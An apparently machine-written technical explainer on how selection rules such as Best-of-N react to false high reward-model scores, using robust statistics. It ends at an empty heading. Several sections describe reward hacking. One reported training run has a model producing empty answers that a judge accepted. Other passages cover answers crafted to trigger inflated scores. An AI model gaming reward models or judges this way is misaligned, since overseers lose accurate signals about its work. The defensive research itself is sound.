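# Selection rules with bounded influence as a defense against reward model outliers

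## What is a selection rule, and how is its sensitivity to outliers measured?

Language models choose their words partly at random, so they usually give different answers when asked the same question twice. Developers can therefore have a model draft several candidate answers, score each with a second model, and keep one that scored well. A selection rule turns the scores of N candidates into a probability of choosing each. A few wrong scores can decide which answer is kept, so it matters how sensitive the rule is to them. Robust statistics, the branch of statistics that deals with wrong values in data, has had two measures of this sensitivity since the 1960s, the influence function and the breakdown point.

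### Choosing among candidates

The reference model is the model that drafts the candidates, before any selection or further training. The reward model gives each answer a score meant to predict how good people would find it. Developers often train it on comparisons in which people marked the better of two answers. An answer's true quality is what the score is meant to measure, such as correctness or a person's considered judgment. A false high score is one far above what the true quality warrants, whether by accident or because somebody wrote the answer to trigger it.

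The best-known selection rule is Best-of-N, which draws N candidates and returns the one with the highest score. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) call this rule "optimistic" because it assumes that a higher score reliably means a better answer. When this assumption fails, harder selection produces reward hacking, in which the score rises while true quality stays the same or falls.

Best-of-N belongs to a larger family. Hsu and colleagues describe selection in general as a reweighting of the reference model:

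$$P(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, w(r(y))$$

Here π_ref(y) is the probability that the reference model produces the answer y, r(y) is the score of that answer, and w is a function that normally rises with the score. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can list every possible answer, so in practice a program applies this rule, called a weighting rule, by drawing N candidates from the reference model and picking one with probability proportional to w. The drawing already accounts for π_ref, because likely answers turn up more often.

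The choice of w then determines how the rule behaves. A common choice is exponential, w = exp(r/λ), where λ is the temperature. With three candidates scoring 1, 2 and 3, this rule picks the top candidate about 67% of the time at a temperature of 1 and about 98% of the time at 0.25. As λ shrinks toward zero, the rule approaches Best-of-N. A linear rule makes w proportional to the score, or zero if the score is negative. With the same three candidates, it picks the top one only half the time.

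Developers apply these rules at two stages, one of which is when the model answers a prompt. Selection at this stage needs no retraining and works even on a model available only through a paid interface. It requires the computing time to generate N drafts, and no rule can return a good answer that the reference model never drafts.

The other stage is training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback adjusts the model to raise the expected score, minus a penalty for straying from the reference model. With the usual penalty, the ideal result is exactly the exponential weighting rule, with λ as the strength of the penalty. Some developers instead run Best-of-N and train the model to imitate the winners. A false high score during training can affect many later answers, while one at answering time spoils only that answer.

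### Five readings and one error

The effect of a wrong value is easiest to see in an example without language models. Suppose somebody measures the same length five times and gets 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1 and 10.2, but writes 1,000 instead of 9.8 when copying the list. The table shows how this error affects three summaries of the data, and how a larger error would affect them.

| | Correct readings | 9.8 becomes 1,000 | 9.8 becomes 1,000,000 |
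|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10.0 | 208.04 | 200,008.04 |
| Median | 10.0 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| Maximum | 10.2 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

The mean moves by a fifth of the error. The median, the middle value of the sorted list, moves one place along and stays there however large the error grows. The maximum becomes the erroneous value, but only because the error is high. If the person had written −1,000 instead, the maximum would still be 10.2. Best-of-N selects the response with the maximum score, so the errors that can control its choice are the high ones.

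Such slips are common in real data. In *Robust Estimation*, Frank Hampel (1973) gathered reports from engineering, industry, a medical clinic and earthquake stations, and concluded that it is normal for 5 to 10% of the entries in a body of data to be wrong. He also re-examined a famous set of ten numbers, published in 1905, on how much longer patients slept with one drug than with another. Nine of the ten lie between 0.0 and 2.4 and the tenth is 4.6, although textbooks had long presented the data as well-behaved. The median is 1.30, and every robust estimate that Hampel tried fell between 1.24 and 1.40, but the one doubtful value raised the mean to 1.58.

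### Contamination

The theory of such cases began with John Tukey, who asked around 1960 what happens to standard methods when the data depart slightly from the textbook bell curve. Much of his work circulated in technical reports, draft memoranda and lectures, as Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, recalls. Peter Huber himself had taken up the subject in 1961. Three years later Huber, in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, gave the question the mathematical form that it still has:

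$$F = (1-\varepsilon)\,\Phi + \varepsilon H$$

Φ is the distribution of the good data, in his case the bell curve. H is an unknown distribution of bad data, and ε is the share of all the data that comes from H. Each observation is therefore good with probability 1 − ε and can otherwise take any value. This mixing is called contamination. In selection, the good data would be the scores that track true quality, and the contamination would be the false scores.

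Even mild contamination can make the mean much less efficient. Tukey considered data in which a tenth of the values come from a bell curve three times as wide as the rest, which produces few noticeably odd values. Hampel reports that the mean then has an efficiency of about 70%, so it needs roughly 100 observations to reach the precision that the best possible method gets from 70. Cutting off the top and bottom 6% of the values before averaging keeps efficiency above 95% at every contamination level from zero to 10%. This trimming loses a few percent of precision when the data are clean, but gains far more than that when a tenth of them are contaminated.

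### The influence function

How much does one bad value matter, and does it matter more the further out it lies? Hampel answered this in his doctoral thesis of 1968 with what he called the influence curve, now usually the influence function. Let T be any quantity computed from a distribution F, such as its mean. Replace a small share ε of the data by the single value x, see how far T moves, divide by ε, and let ε shrink to zero:

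$$IF(x) = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{T\big((1-\varepsilon)F + \varepsilon\,\delta_x\big) - T(F)}{\varepsilon}$$

Here δ_x is a distribution that puts all its weight on x. The formula gives the rate at which the result changes as contamination at x begins, which is why *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation (1974)* treats it as essentially the first derivative of an estimator.

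Mixing in a share ε of the value x changes the mean from μ to (1 − ε)μ + εx. The difference is ε(x − μ), so the mean's influence function is x − μ, which grows without limit as x does. In the example, x − μ is 990, and a fifth of that is 198, which is almost exactly how much the mean rose.

Placing a share ε of the data at any point x above the median raises the median by about ε/(2f), where f is the density of the data at the median. The influence is therefore 1/(2f) for every x above the median and −1/(2f) for every x below it. The median thus has bounded influence, which means that a single corrupted value can change the result only by a limited amount, however extreme it is.

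The maximum is more sensitive to outliers than the mean. If x lies above all the good data, any share ε of contamination at x moves the maximum to x. This change does not shrink with ε, so dividing it by ε gives a quantity that grows without limit as ε approaches zero.

Some methods fall between the mean and the median and let the designer choose how much influence a reading can have. Each reading can be thought of as pulling the estimate toward itself, with the estimate at the point where the pulls cancel. If the pull equals the distance, that point is the mean. In 1964 Huber proposed letting the pull grow with distance up to a limit k and holding it constant beyond that. He proved that this estimator has the smallest worst-case variance when the contamination is symmetric. With k = 0.2, the reading of 1,000 pulls no harder than a reading 0.2 above the estimate would. The estimate is 10.1,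 and it would be the same if that reading were 1,000,000.

Hampel went further and let the pull fall back to zero for very distant values. In one version, the pull grows until a value's distance from the estimate reaches 2.5 times the typical spread of the data, stays constant up to 4.5 times, and then falls to zero at 9.5 times. The five readings have a typical spread (their median distance from the median) of 0.1, so 1,000 lies far past the cutoff. When started from the median, the procedure gives 10.05, the mean of the four good readings. Methods in which the influence of extreme values falls back to zero are called redescending. Kobayashi (2025), in *A Unified Representation of Density-Power-Based Divergences Reducible to M-Estimation*, counts this property among the key indicators of robustness.

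A selection rule whose influence is only bounded still gives a very high score as much weight as a fairly high one, whereas a fully redescending rule would pass over the highest scores.

### The breakdown point

The influence function is a derivative, so it describes the effect of a small amount of corruption but cannot show what happens when a third of the data is wrong. The breakdown point is the smallest share of corrupted values that can drive a result wherever an adversary wants. In *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, Hampel (2005) recalls that in his thesis he needed some indication of how far the linear approximation could be trusted, and used the nearest point at which the result goes to infinity. He credits a 1967 paper by Joseph Hodges on the "tolerance of extreme values" as an inspiration. His rule of thumb for combining the two measures is that,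 under mild conditions, the influence function predicts the damage very accurately up to about a quarter of the breakdown point and remains usable somewhat beyond half of it.

Hampel's definition applied to idealized, infinitely large samples. David Donoho and Huber gave the version for finite data in 1983. *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination (2025)* restates it as the smallest share of the enlarged sample that arbitrary values added to good observations must make up to push the estimate beyond every bound. With five good readings, one added value can do this to the mean, a share of one sixth. The median stays bounded until there are as many added values as good ones, a share of one half.

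Other writers define the breakdown point by replacing good values instead of adding bad ones, which changes the results slightly. Replacing two of the five readings with 1,000 leaves the median at 10.2, but replacing three raises it to 1,000, so the breakdown point is 3/5. This matches the formula (n + 1)/(2n), for an odd number n of observations, which *Huber-Wasserstein barycenters for robust distribution-valued data (2026)* derives for a robust average of whole distributions. The mean and the maximum have a breakdown point of 1/n, which approaches zero as the sample grows.

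Bounded influence does not guarantee a high breakdown point. A mean that drops the top and bottom tenth of the data has bounded influence, yet it fails once more than a tenth of the values are wrong on the same side. Huber (1984), in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators*, proved that symmetric methods have a breakdown point of one half if their pull is bounded and never decreases with distance. The breakdown point of redescending methods depends on the details and is generally lower, according to *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination*. This may be because a redescending method can settle on an outlier. With the five readings, Hampel's pulls also cancel at an estimate of 1,000, because the four good readings are too far away to have any pull, so the method needs a sound starting point.

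Both measures need a small change for selection rules, because a false score cannot drive a probability to infinity. The breakdown point of a selection rule is the smallest share of corrupted candidates that can make the rule choose one of them. A rule has bounded influence if one corrupted score, however extreme, can raise its candidate's chance of being chosen only up to some limit below one.

### Why selection is harder than estimation

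Robust estimation can discount outliers with almost no loss because it estimates the center of a data set, which is where most of the data are. A reading of 1,000 among readings near 10 carries almost no information about that center. Hampel was explicit that this reasoning has limits, and gave the example of average income, where a few very large values are real and belong in the answer. For such data he saw little remedy except to use a suitable model of the distribution and take great care with its extremes, or otherwise to "hope and pray".

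Outliers are a more severe problem for selection than for average income, because selection is meant to find the extreme. Suppose that five candidate answers receive scores of 9.9, 10.0, 10.1, 10.2 and 1,000. If the score of 1,000 is accurate, a rule that returns the median candidate misses the kind of answer that drawing five candidates was meant to find. If the score is false, the answer that received it may be the worst of the five. A rule that uses only scores cannot distinguish these cases, so any limit on how much a false high score can affect the selection also limits how much an excellent answer can benefit from its score.

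## Do reward models really give false high scores?

Limiting the influence of high scores helps only if false high scores are common enough or harmful enough. Evidence from 2024 to 2026 shows that reward models differ greatly in both. Many rarely overrate an ordinary answer enough to cause a bad choice among a few dozen candidates. But with at least one older model, choosing among thousands of candidates gave worse answers than taking a single draft. Several language models used as judges have also accepted answers with no content.

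### Accidents, biases and crafted answers

Some false high scores are accidents, because a reward model estimates quality imprecisely and the error sometimes favors a poor answer. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) reports that on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems, the scores of correct and wrong answers overlapped substantially, and some correct answers scored lower than wrong answers to the same problem.

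Other errors are systematic. The reward model gives credit for a feature that often accompanies quality but does not guarantee it, which raises the score of every draft that has the feature. Length is a common example. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a long, multi-step mathematical answer that was wrong and ignored the required format, yet scored higher than 99.8% of the answers in the test. This bias can get worse as N grows, because a larger set of drafts contains more elaborate ones. Judges can have the same bias. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that less capable judges may accept very long wrong answers as correct. Standard tests may not reveal either accidental or systematic errors. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cautions that developers who look only at benchmark results can overlook poor calibration.

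People can also write an answer to get a false high score, either by hand or with a program that repeatedly changes the text and keeps the changes that raise the score. Training can have the same effect unintentionally. If the model being trained happens to produce a kind of answer that the reward model overrates, reinforcement makes that kind of answer more frequent.

### Light and heavy tails

The damage depends on how large the errors get as well as on how often they occur. The tail of a distribution is the part far from its center. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, use the standard definition, by which a quantity X has a heavy tail if

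$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{tx}\, \Pr(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0$$

A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential. The bell curve has a light tail, while Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom has a heavy one because the chance falls only as 1/x³. The table compares the two when both have a standard deviation of 1.

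| | Bell curve (light) | Student's t (heavy) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error above 3 | 1 in 741 | 1 in 144 |
| Chance of an error above 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 617 |
| Chance of an error above 10 | 1 in 10²³ | 1 in 4,769 |
| Median largest error in 100 draws | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Median largest error in 10,000 draws | 3.8 | 14.5 |

With 100 draws, the light and heavy tails are hard to tell apart. Between 100 and 10,000 draws, the largest error grows by about half under the light tail and almost fivefold under the heavy one.

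The tail also determines how informative an extreme score is about quality. Suppose a good answer has a true quality of 1, a bad one has a true quality of 0, and the score is the quality plus an error. With bell-curve errors, a good answer is 90 times as likely as a bad one to score 5, and this ratio keeps rising with the score. With the heavy-tailed errors from the table, the ratio is only 2.3 at a score of 5 and falls to 1.2 at a score of 20, so the most extreme scores carry almost no information about quality.

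*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this, assuming that true quality has an upper limit and that errors do not depend on true quality. If the errors follow a bell curve, Best-of-N approaches the best possible quality as N grows. If they have a heavy tail, it eventually does no better than picking a draft at random. The Laplace distribution, whose tail shrinks exactly exponentially, falls between these cases, and the gains level off.

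Whether a reward model's errors are independent of answer quality matters as much as the shape of their tail. Gui and colleagues show that if bad answers get the noisiest scores, even normally distributed errors can make Best-of-N do worse than choosing at random. The highest scores then come mostly from bad answers, because their scores vary most.

### Tail measurements on reward models

Kwa and colleagues had proved that the usual penalty for straying from the reference model cannot contain heavy-tailed errors, so they tested whether the scores of two open reward models have heavy tails. One was a small OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B, and the other was the medium-sized Starling 7B-alpha. Each scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, the word fragments from which language models build text. Starling also scored 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat. Random sampling seldom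 reaches the far tail, so they also used an automated search that altered a sequence of tokens step by step to raise Starling's score.

The small model's scores for random tokens and Starling's scores for the Llama texts were both close to a bell curve. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. The search found a sequence that scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's own texts, but the chance that Llama would write that sequence was about 1 in 10⁵⁸², so Best-of-N would never draw it in practice. Kwa and colleagues concluded that the reward models were consistent with light-tailed errors.

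This result is now mainly of historical interest, and the evidence was indirect even then. The experiment inferred the tails of the errors from the tails of the scores, and it used random tokens, which look nothing like a working model's drafts. The researchers also noted that others had already seen true quality fall under strong optimization, which light-tailed, independent errors would not explain. They suspected that the errors depend on quality.

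Results for what appears to be the same OpenAssistant model support that suspicion. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) generated about 20,000 answers to each question and ran Best-of-N on random subsets of 8,192. When the OpenAssistant model chose among answers by the language model Mistral-7B, accuracy was 12% lower than with a single answer on GSM8K, and 20% lower on a set of harder math problems. With ArmoRM, a larger reward model, Best-of-N instead raised accuracy by 64% and 102%. A reward model's scores can therefore look light-tailed and still mislead Best-of-N.

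In an appendix, Huang and colleagues plotted the scores four reward models gave to correct and wrong answers to one GSM8K problem. ArmoRM separated the two groups best. Its highest score for a wrong answer was lower than its highest score for a correct one, so with enough candidates Best-of-N would always choose a correct answer. This explains why more candidates need not do harm, but one problem cannot show how common such separation is, and the researchers did not estimate how heavy the tails were.

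Estimates of tail heaviness are easy to get wrong. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, estimated the tail index of scores from programs that rate the toxicity of text. The index is positive for heavy tails and zero or negative for lighter ones. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a language model appeared to raise the index by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference shrank to 0.009. A scoring scale that stops at 1 also wrongly suggested heavy tails, producing index estimates of 0.9 to 1.2 that fell to zero or slightly below once Zhou converted the scores to an unbounded scale. Reward models may behave differently from toxicity scorers, but the statistical pitfalls are the same, and Zhou notes that Kwa and colleagues did not check whether their estimates were stable in this way.

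Gui and colleagues avoided the problem by using answers whose correctness they could check and measuring directly whether Best-of-N gets worse as N grows. Their largest test used public data with 32 answers to each prompt, from four language models on five kinds of task, and covered 65 combinations of task and reward model. Failures at the top of the score range were rare, and all occurred in code generation. In a second test, four reward models scored 256 answers to each problem in two math collections. None showed a statistically clear decline when given both the question and the answer. When they withheld the question, one reward model did best with four candidates on the harder collection, and its accuracy was six percentage points lower with 256.

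### Restraining extreme scores during training

*On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) attributes extreme scores to the usual way of training reward models. A reward model turns the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, called the hidden state. The score is the product of the size (norm) of this hidden state, the norm of a learned weight vector, and the cosine of the angle between the two. Training on human comparisons favors a large gap between the scores of the preferred and the rejected answer. The norm of the weight vector stayed close to 1 in the experiments, so the gap grew through the hidden states. Their norms came to vary widely, which Hong and colleagues consider the main reason reward models do poorly on unfamiliar answers.

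Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization, adds a penalty to the usual training loss for comparisons, L_BT:

$$L = L_{BT} + \lambda \left( \frac{1}{2|B|} \sum_{i=1}^{|B|} \big(r_i^{\text{preferred}} + r_i^{\text{rejected}}\big) \right)^2$$

The batch B is the comparisons that the program processes in one step, and λ here is the strength of the penalty, not the temperature of a selection rule. The term in parentheses is the average score in the batch, so the penalty is smallest when the scores add up to zero.

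This formula penalizes a shift of all scores together, which the usual loss ignores because it depends only on differences between scores. Hong and colleagues describe it as a penalty on individual outliers, but a batch with scores of 100, −100, 1 and −1 has an average of zero and incurs no penalty. The penalty did make the norms less dispersed in the experiments, but the formula alone does not explain why.

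The researchers trained reward models on 51,200 comparisons of answers by 17 language models, using ArmoRM in place of human judgment. They measured agreement with ArmoRM by Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. On new prompts, an ordinary reward model had a τ of 0.705 for answers by the same 17 language models and 0.587 for answers by four others. Reward models with the penalty agreed best with ArmoRM in all four combinations of familiar or new prompts and familiar or new language models.

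The benefits were less clear for a larger reward model, with eight billion parameters, on RM-Bench, a benchmark of answer pairs. The strongest penalty raised accuracy from 47.8% to 55.7% on pairs with subtle differences but lowered it from 88.4% to 81.9% on easy pairs. Overall accuracy stayed at 70%. A language model trained on scores with a milder penalty gave answers that were 39% shorter than those of a model trained on ordinary scores. Its length-corrected win rate was 9.0%, compared with 8.4% for the other model. The penalty seems to have reduced the bias toward length more than it improved the answers.

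### Judges that accept empty answers

Language models used as judges often only label an answer correct or incorrect, and training treats that label as a score of 1 or 0. These scores have no long tail, but a false 1 is still the highest possible score, so the harm from these judges' errors depends on how often they occur.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found the problem when a training run collapsed. The model in training had stopped solving problems and wrote only a few words announcing a solution, which the judge kept marking as correct. The researchers then gave ten similarly empty answers, including single punctuation marks and a blank space, to a range of judges on five sets of questions. Each judge was also given the right answer and only had to decide whether the two matched. On average, Llama 3 70B accepted 81% of the empty answers, Qwen2.5-72B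 67%, GPT-4o 15%, Claude 4 Sonnet 12% and GPT-o1 6%. Ordinary tests did little to reveal this, since Qwen2.5-72B made the right decision 94% of the time on a standard benchmark for judges.

This weakness is fairly easy to fix once somebody has found it. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 answers, cut each down to its first sentence, labeled them all as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The two judges they trained on this mixture accepted 0.1% and 0.8% of the empty answers, without losing accuracy on normal ones.

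More recent judges still differ widely in how often they accept worthless answers. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested seven judges with 14 kinds of worthless answer on 471 math problems. One specialized judge accepted each kind on at most 0.4% of the problems, and a general model from 2026 had essentially one weak spot. Another specialized judge accepted two of the kinds on more than 60% of the problems each. It was more accurate on normal answers than the model its developers built it from (97.9% against 93.3%), but that model accepted the same two kinds on only 13% and 37% of the problems.

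A judge's weakness does harm only if the model produces answers that trigger it. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiply the rate at which the model writes a kind of worthless answer by the rate at which the judge accepts it. They tested this product in training runs where they had deliberately made such answers more common. In all 12 runs where exploitation occurred, the product correctly predicted which kind of answer the model would exploit first. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted this correctly in six of them.

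### Why more candidates find rare errors

Without such interference, worthless answers were very rare. Lyu and colleagues found 19 among 174,760 responses of a small language model, or about 1 in 9,200. If each draft has a chance p of receiving a false high score, the chance that at least one of N drafts does so is

$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

If the probability p that a draft is worthless is 1 in 9,200, and the judge accepts every worthless answer, the chance that at least one draft gets a false high score is 0.2% for 16 drafts, 1.1% for 100, 10% for 1,000 and 59% for 8,192. Best-of-N then chooses that draft whenever its score is higher than all the others. If the judge gives only 1 or 0, a worthless answer ties with any correct drafts, but it may be the only draft with a 1 when the problem is too hard for the model.

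More drafts also make it more likely that at least one is good, but this benefit levels off sooner. If one draft in five is correct, 16 drafts include at least one correct answer 97% of the time. Further drafts can add little to that, while the chance of a rare error keeps growing almost in proportion to N. Accuracy can therefore rise at first and then fall as N increases.

The same arithmetic limits what a test with few candidates can show. Gui and colleagues point out that Best-of-N depends mainly on the top 1/N of the score range. If a reward model is wrong only about the 0.01% of answers it scores highest, Best-of-N picks one of those answers 0.3% of the time with 32 candidates but 56% of the time with 8,192. Even errors with a technically heavy tail can go unnoticed. In simulations where errors followed a Student's t-distribution with 30 degrees of freedom, accuracy was still rising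 at 512 candidates. Rare failures among 32 answers are therefore compatible with the losses that Huang and colleagues saw among 8,192, although the two studies also used different reward models.

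## How much can a few false scores change the choice?

If a candidate has a falsely high score, the harm depends on the selection rule. Best-of-N picks the candidate with the highest score, however small its lead, while some other rules give even an extremely high score only a modest advantage. These differences can be calculated exactly in small examples.

The calculation can assume either of two kinds of contamination. In the first, the N candidates are fixed and some have arbitrary scores, for instance because an outsider supplied one of the answers. In the second, the reference model generates overrated answers at some rate, so a set of candidates may contain several or none. Best-of-N is as fragile as a rule can be under the first kind, but its sensitivity is bounded under the second.

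### One false score among 16 candidates

Suppose that 15 of 16 candidates have an honest score of 0 and the last one has a false score Δ. A weighting rule then picks the false candidate with probability

$$s = \frac{w(\Delta)}{w(\Delta) + 15\,w(0)}$$

With a temperature of 1, the exponential weight is 1 for each honest candidate and e^Δ for the false one. The linear rule needs an adjustment, because weights strictly proportional to the score would be zero for all the honest candidates and would leave the false one as the only choice. Using 1 + r as the weight avoids this and gives honest candidates the same weight as under the exponential rule. Hsu and colleagues have a family of weights that connects the two:

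$$w(r) = \left[1 + (\alpha - 1)\frac{r}{\lambda}\right]_+^{1/(\alpha-1)}$$

The plus sign means that a negative value in the brackets counts as zero. At α = 2 the weight is 1 + r/λ, and as α approaches 1 it becomes exp(r/λ).

The table compares these two rules with Best-of-N and three others. The clipped rule uses exponential weights capped at 4. Of the last two rules, one picks at random from the four highest-scoring candidates and the other picks at random from all 16.

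| Chance of choosing the false candidate | Δ = 1 | Δ = 3 | Δ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Exponential weights | 15% | 57% | 99.9% |
| Linear weights (1 + r) | 12% | 21% | 42% |
| Exponential weights clipped at 4 | 15% | 21% | 21% |
| Random pick from the top four | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Uniform pick | 6% | 6% | 6% |

Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, so a false score of 0.001 has the same effect as one of 10. Exponential weights also depend on the size of the lead. With them, the false candidate is chosen half the time at a score of 2.7, where e^Δ equals 15, and 99% of the time at 7.3. With linear weights, it needs a score of 14 to be chosen half the time and 1,484 to be chosen 99% of the time. Linear weights therefore raise the false score needed to dominate the choice but don't prevent it, because any weight that grows without limit eventually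 exceeds the other 15 combined. The same is true of the rules between exponential and linear weighting. At α = 1.5, a candidate with a false score of 10 is chosen 71% of the time.

The number of honest candidates needed to offset a false score depends on the selection rule. If one candidate has a false score of 10 and every honest candidate scores 0, reducing the false candidate's chance of being chosen to one half takes 11 honest candidates with linear weights and 22,026 with exponential weights. Best-of-N always chooses the false candidate, however many honest ones are added.

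The example exaggerates the effect of small false scores on Best-of-N, because honest scores vary in practice. If the 15 honest scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a false score of 1 beats all of them only 7% of the time, about as often as a uniform random pick would choose it. A false score of 3 still wins 98% of the time, and a false score of 10 wins practically always.

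The figures for linear weights also depend on where the scale's zero is. If all 16 scores were 10 higher, the false candidate with a lead of 10 would have a weight of 21 and the others 11 each, so its chance would fall from 42% to 11%. The rules that use exponential weights or ranks would be unaffected, except for the clipped one. The zero of a reward model trained on comparisons is arbitrary, so the developer has to choose one.

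The range of the scores also matters. Hsu and colleagues credit the linear rule with "bounded influence", but they first rescale all scores to lie between 0 and 1, and on that scale exponential weights have a limit too. The linear rule's advantage there is its much lower limit. At a temperature of 0.1, the highest possible weight is 11 under the linear rule and 22,026 under the exponential one (see the last column of the table).

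### Small errors in many scores

A selection rule can be stable when all scores are slightly wrong and still fail when one is badly wrong. *Swiss-Knife* (Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues, 2026) proves a result about small errors in all scores. Its system builds an answer step by step, choosing each step from several candidates. It compares the candidates in pairs, adds up each candidate's results to get a rating, and can then apply exponential weights to the ratings.

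A rule that takes the highest score can change its choice as soon as errors in the scores exceed half the top candidate's lead over the second. Lowering the first score and raising the second by slightly more than half the lead reverses their order. If the two are nearly tied, a tiny error is enough.

With pairwise ratings, the selection probabilities change at most in proportion to the error:

$$\text{probability moved} \le \frac{2(N-1)L}{T s}\,\delta$$

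Here δ is the largest error in any score, L is the steepest slope of the function that turns a difference in scores into a comparison result, T is the temperature applied to the ratings, and s is a scale set by the two least uncertain scores. For 16 candidates, a logistic comparison (L = 1/4), and T and s both equal to 1, the right-hand side is 7.5δ. If δ is 0.01, the errors can therefore move at most 7.5% of the probability. If δ is above about 0.13, the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing.

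Plain exponential weights are stable in the same sense, but stability under small errors does not imply bounded influence. At a temperature of 1, raising one score by a small amount δ raises that candidate's chance of being chosen by at most δ/4, yet a false score of 10 still gives its candidate a 99.9% chance.

Pairwise comparisons can also bound influence, but the limit may be too high to help. Suppose a logistic comparison ranges from −½ to ½, and one of 16 candidates has a false, infinitely high score. It gets ½ against each of the 15 others, for a rating of 7.5. If the others are tied with one another, each has a rating of −½ from its loss to the false candidate. The gap of 8 gives the false candidate a 99.5% chance of being chosen at T = 1. At T = 15, which has the same effect as averaging the comparisons instead of adding them, its chance is only 10%.

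### Winning half the choice or all of it

Several false scores together can give false candidates a larger chance of being chosen than one can. The classical breakdown point measures how many it would take to make the choice of a false candidate certain, but a developer would presumably want to know about partial failures too. *The Threshold Breakdown Point* (Ke and Avella Medina, 2026) proposes a measure for these, the smallest share of the data that somebody would have to change to move a result by a chosen amount. As that amount grows without limit, the measure becomes the classical breakdown point. The paper applies it to robust averages and statistical tests, but it suits selection rules equally well if the result is the total probability of choosing a false candidate.

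Suppose that m of the N scores are false and as high as the adversary likes. If a weighting rule has no upper limit on its weights, one false score is enough to push the combined chance as close to 100% as the adversary wants. If no weight can exceed C and the honest candidates have an average weight of A, the combined chance is at most

$$s_m = \frac{mC}{mC + (N-m)A}$$

False candidates have half of the total selection weight when their share of the candidates, m/N, is A/(A + C). In the example's clipped rule, C is 4 and A is 1, so the threshold is one fifth, or 3.2 of the 16 candidates. Three false candidates have 48% of the weight, and four have 57%. Their share stays below 100% as long as any honest candidate has a positive weight.

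When the rule picks at random from the top k, each false score takes one of the k places, so a false candidate is picked half the time with k/2 false scores and every time with k. Under a uniform pick from all N candidates, the chance of picking one of m false candidates is m/N. The table shows how many false scores it takes to reach a given chance with 16 candidates.

| Rule | To win half the choice | To win all of it | Breakdown point |
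|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 1 | 1 | 1/N |
| Exponential weights | 1 | 1 (in the limit) | 1/N |
| Linear weights | 1 | 1 (in the limit) | 1/N |
| Exponential weights clipped at 4 | 4 | 16 | 1 |
| Random pick from the top four | 2 | 4 | k/N |
| Uniform pick | 8 | 16 | 1 |

By the classical measure, the breakdown point, exponential and linear weights are as fragile as Best-of-N, even though linear weights require a far more extreme score. The breakdown point also overstates the protection from clipping. It is 1 whether the weights are clipped at 4 or at a million, but with the limit at a million, one falsely scored response could have more than a 99.99% chance of being chosen. The number of false scores needed to take half the selection probability does show the difference, since it falls from four to one when the limit rises from 4 to a million.

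Another weakness of clipping at a fixed value is that the protection depends on the ratio of C to A. If the 15 honest candidates all scored −3 instead of 0, for example because the question was hard, each would have a weight of only 0.05. One false candidate with the maximum weight of 4 would then be chosen 84% of the time instead of 21%. Subtracting the candidates' median score before computing the weights would bring this back to 21%. The random pick from the top four doesn't need this correction because it uses only ranks.

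### False scores from the reference model

For the second kind of contamination, suppose that the reference model sometimes writes an answer with a false score r and a true quality u. This happens in a share ε of its drafts, and the other drafts follow the original distribution. Let V be the average true quality of the answers that a weighting rule would return without the contamination, and let W be the average weight of the original drafts. In the ideal case of unlimited candidates, the average quality with contamination is

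$$V_\varepsilon = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,W V + \varepsilon\, w(r)\, u}{(1-\varepsilon)\,W + \varepsilon\, w(r)}$$

Subtracting V gives the change in quality:

$$V_\varepsilon - V = \frac{\varepsilon\, w(r)}{(1-\varepsilon)\,W + \varepsilon\, w(r)}\,(u - V)$$

The fraction is the chance that the rule returns the overrated answer, and u − V is how much better or worse that answer is than the rule's usual choice. Dividing by ε and letting ε shrink to zero gives the influence function of the weighting rule:

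$$IF(r, u) = \frac{w(r)}{W}\,(u - V)$$

An overrated answer does no harm on average if its true quality equals V, however wrong its score is. If its quality is lower, the harm grows in proportion to its weight. Kobayashi notes that in the robust averages described earlier, a reading's influence is proportional to the function that sets how strongly it pulls on the estimate. The weight w has the same role in selection. If w has an upper limit, the influence is bounded, and if w falls back to zero for extreme scores, the influence is redescending. Unbounded weights, whether linear or exponential, give unbounded influence.

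The ratio w(r)/W is also how many times as likely an answer is under the rule as under the reference model, at least while the contamination is slight. A limit on this ratio is a density-ratio cap.

Suppose that 1% of the drafts have a false score of 10 and the rest have honest scores of 0, so that W is 1. With linear weights, the influence function predicts that the overrated drafts will make up 11% of the choices, and the exact figure is 10%. With weights clipped at 4, the prediction is 4% and the exact figure is 3.9%. With exponential weights, the prediction is an impossible 22,026%, and the exact figure is 99.6%. The prediction is accurate only when the overrated drafts make up a small share of the choices, which for exponential weights in this example requires a contamination rate far below 1 in 22,026.

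### Why Best-of-N has bounded influence

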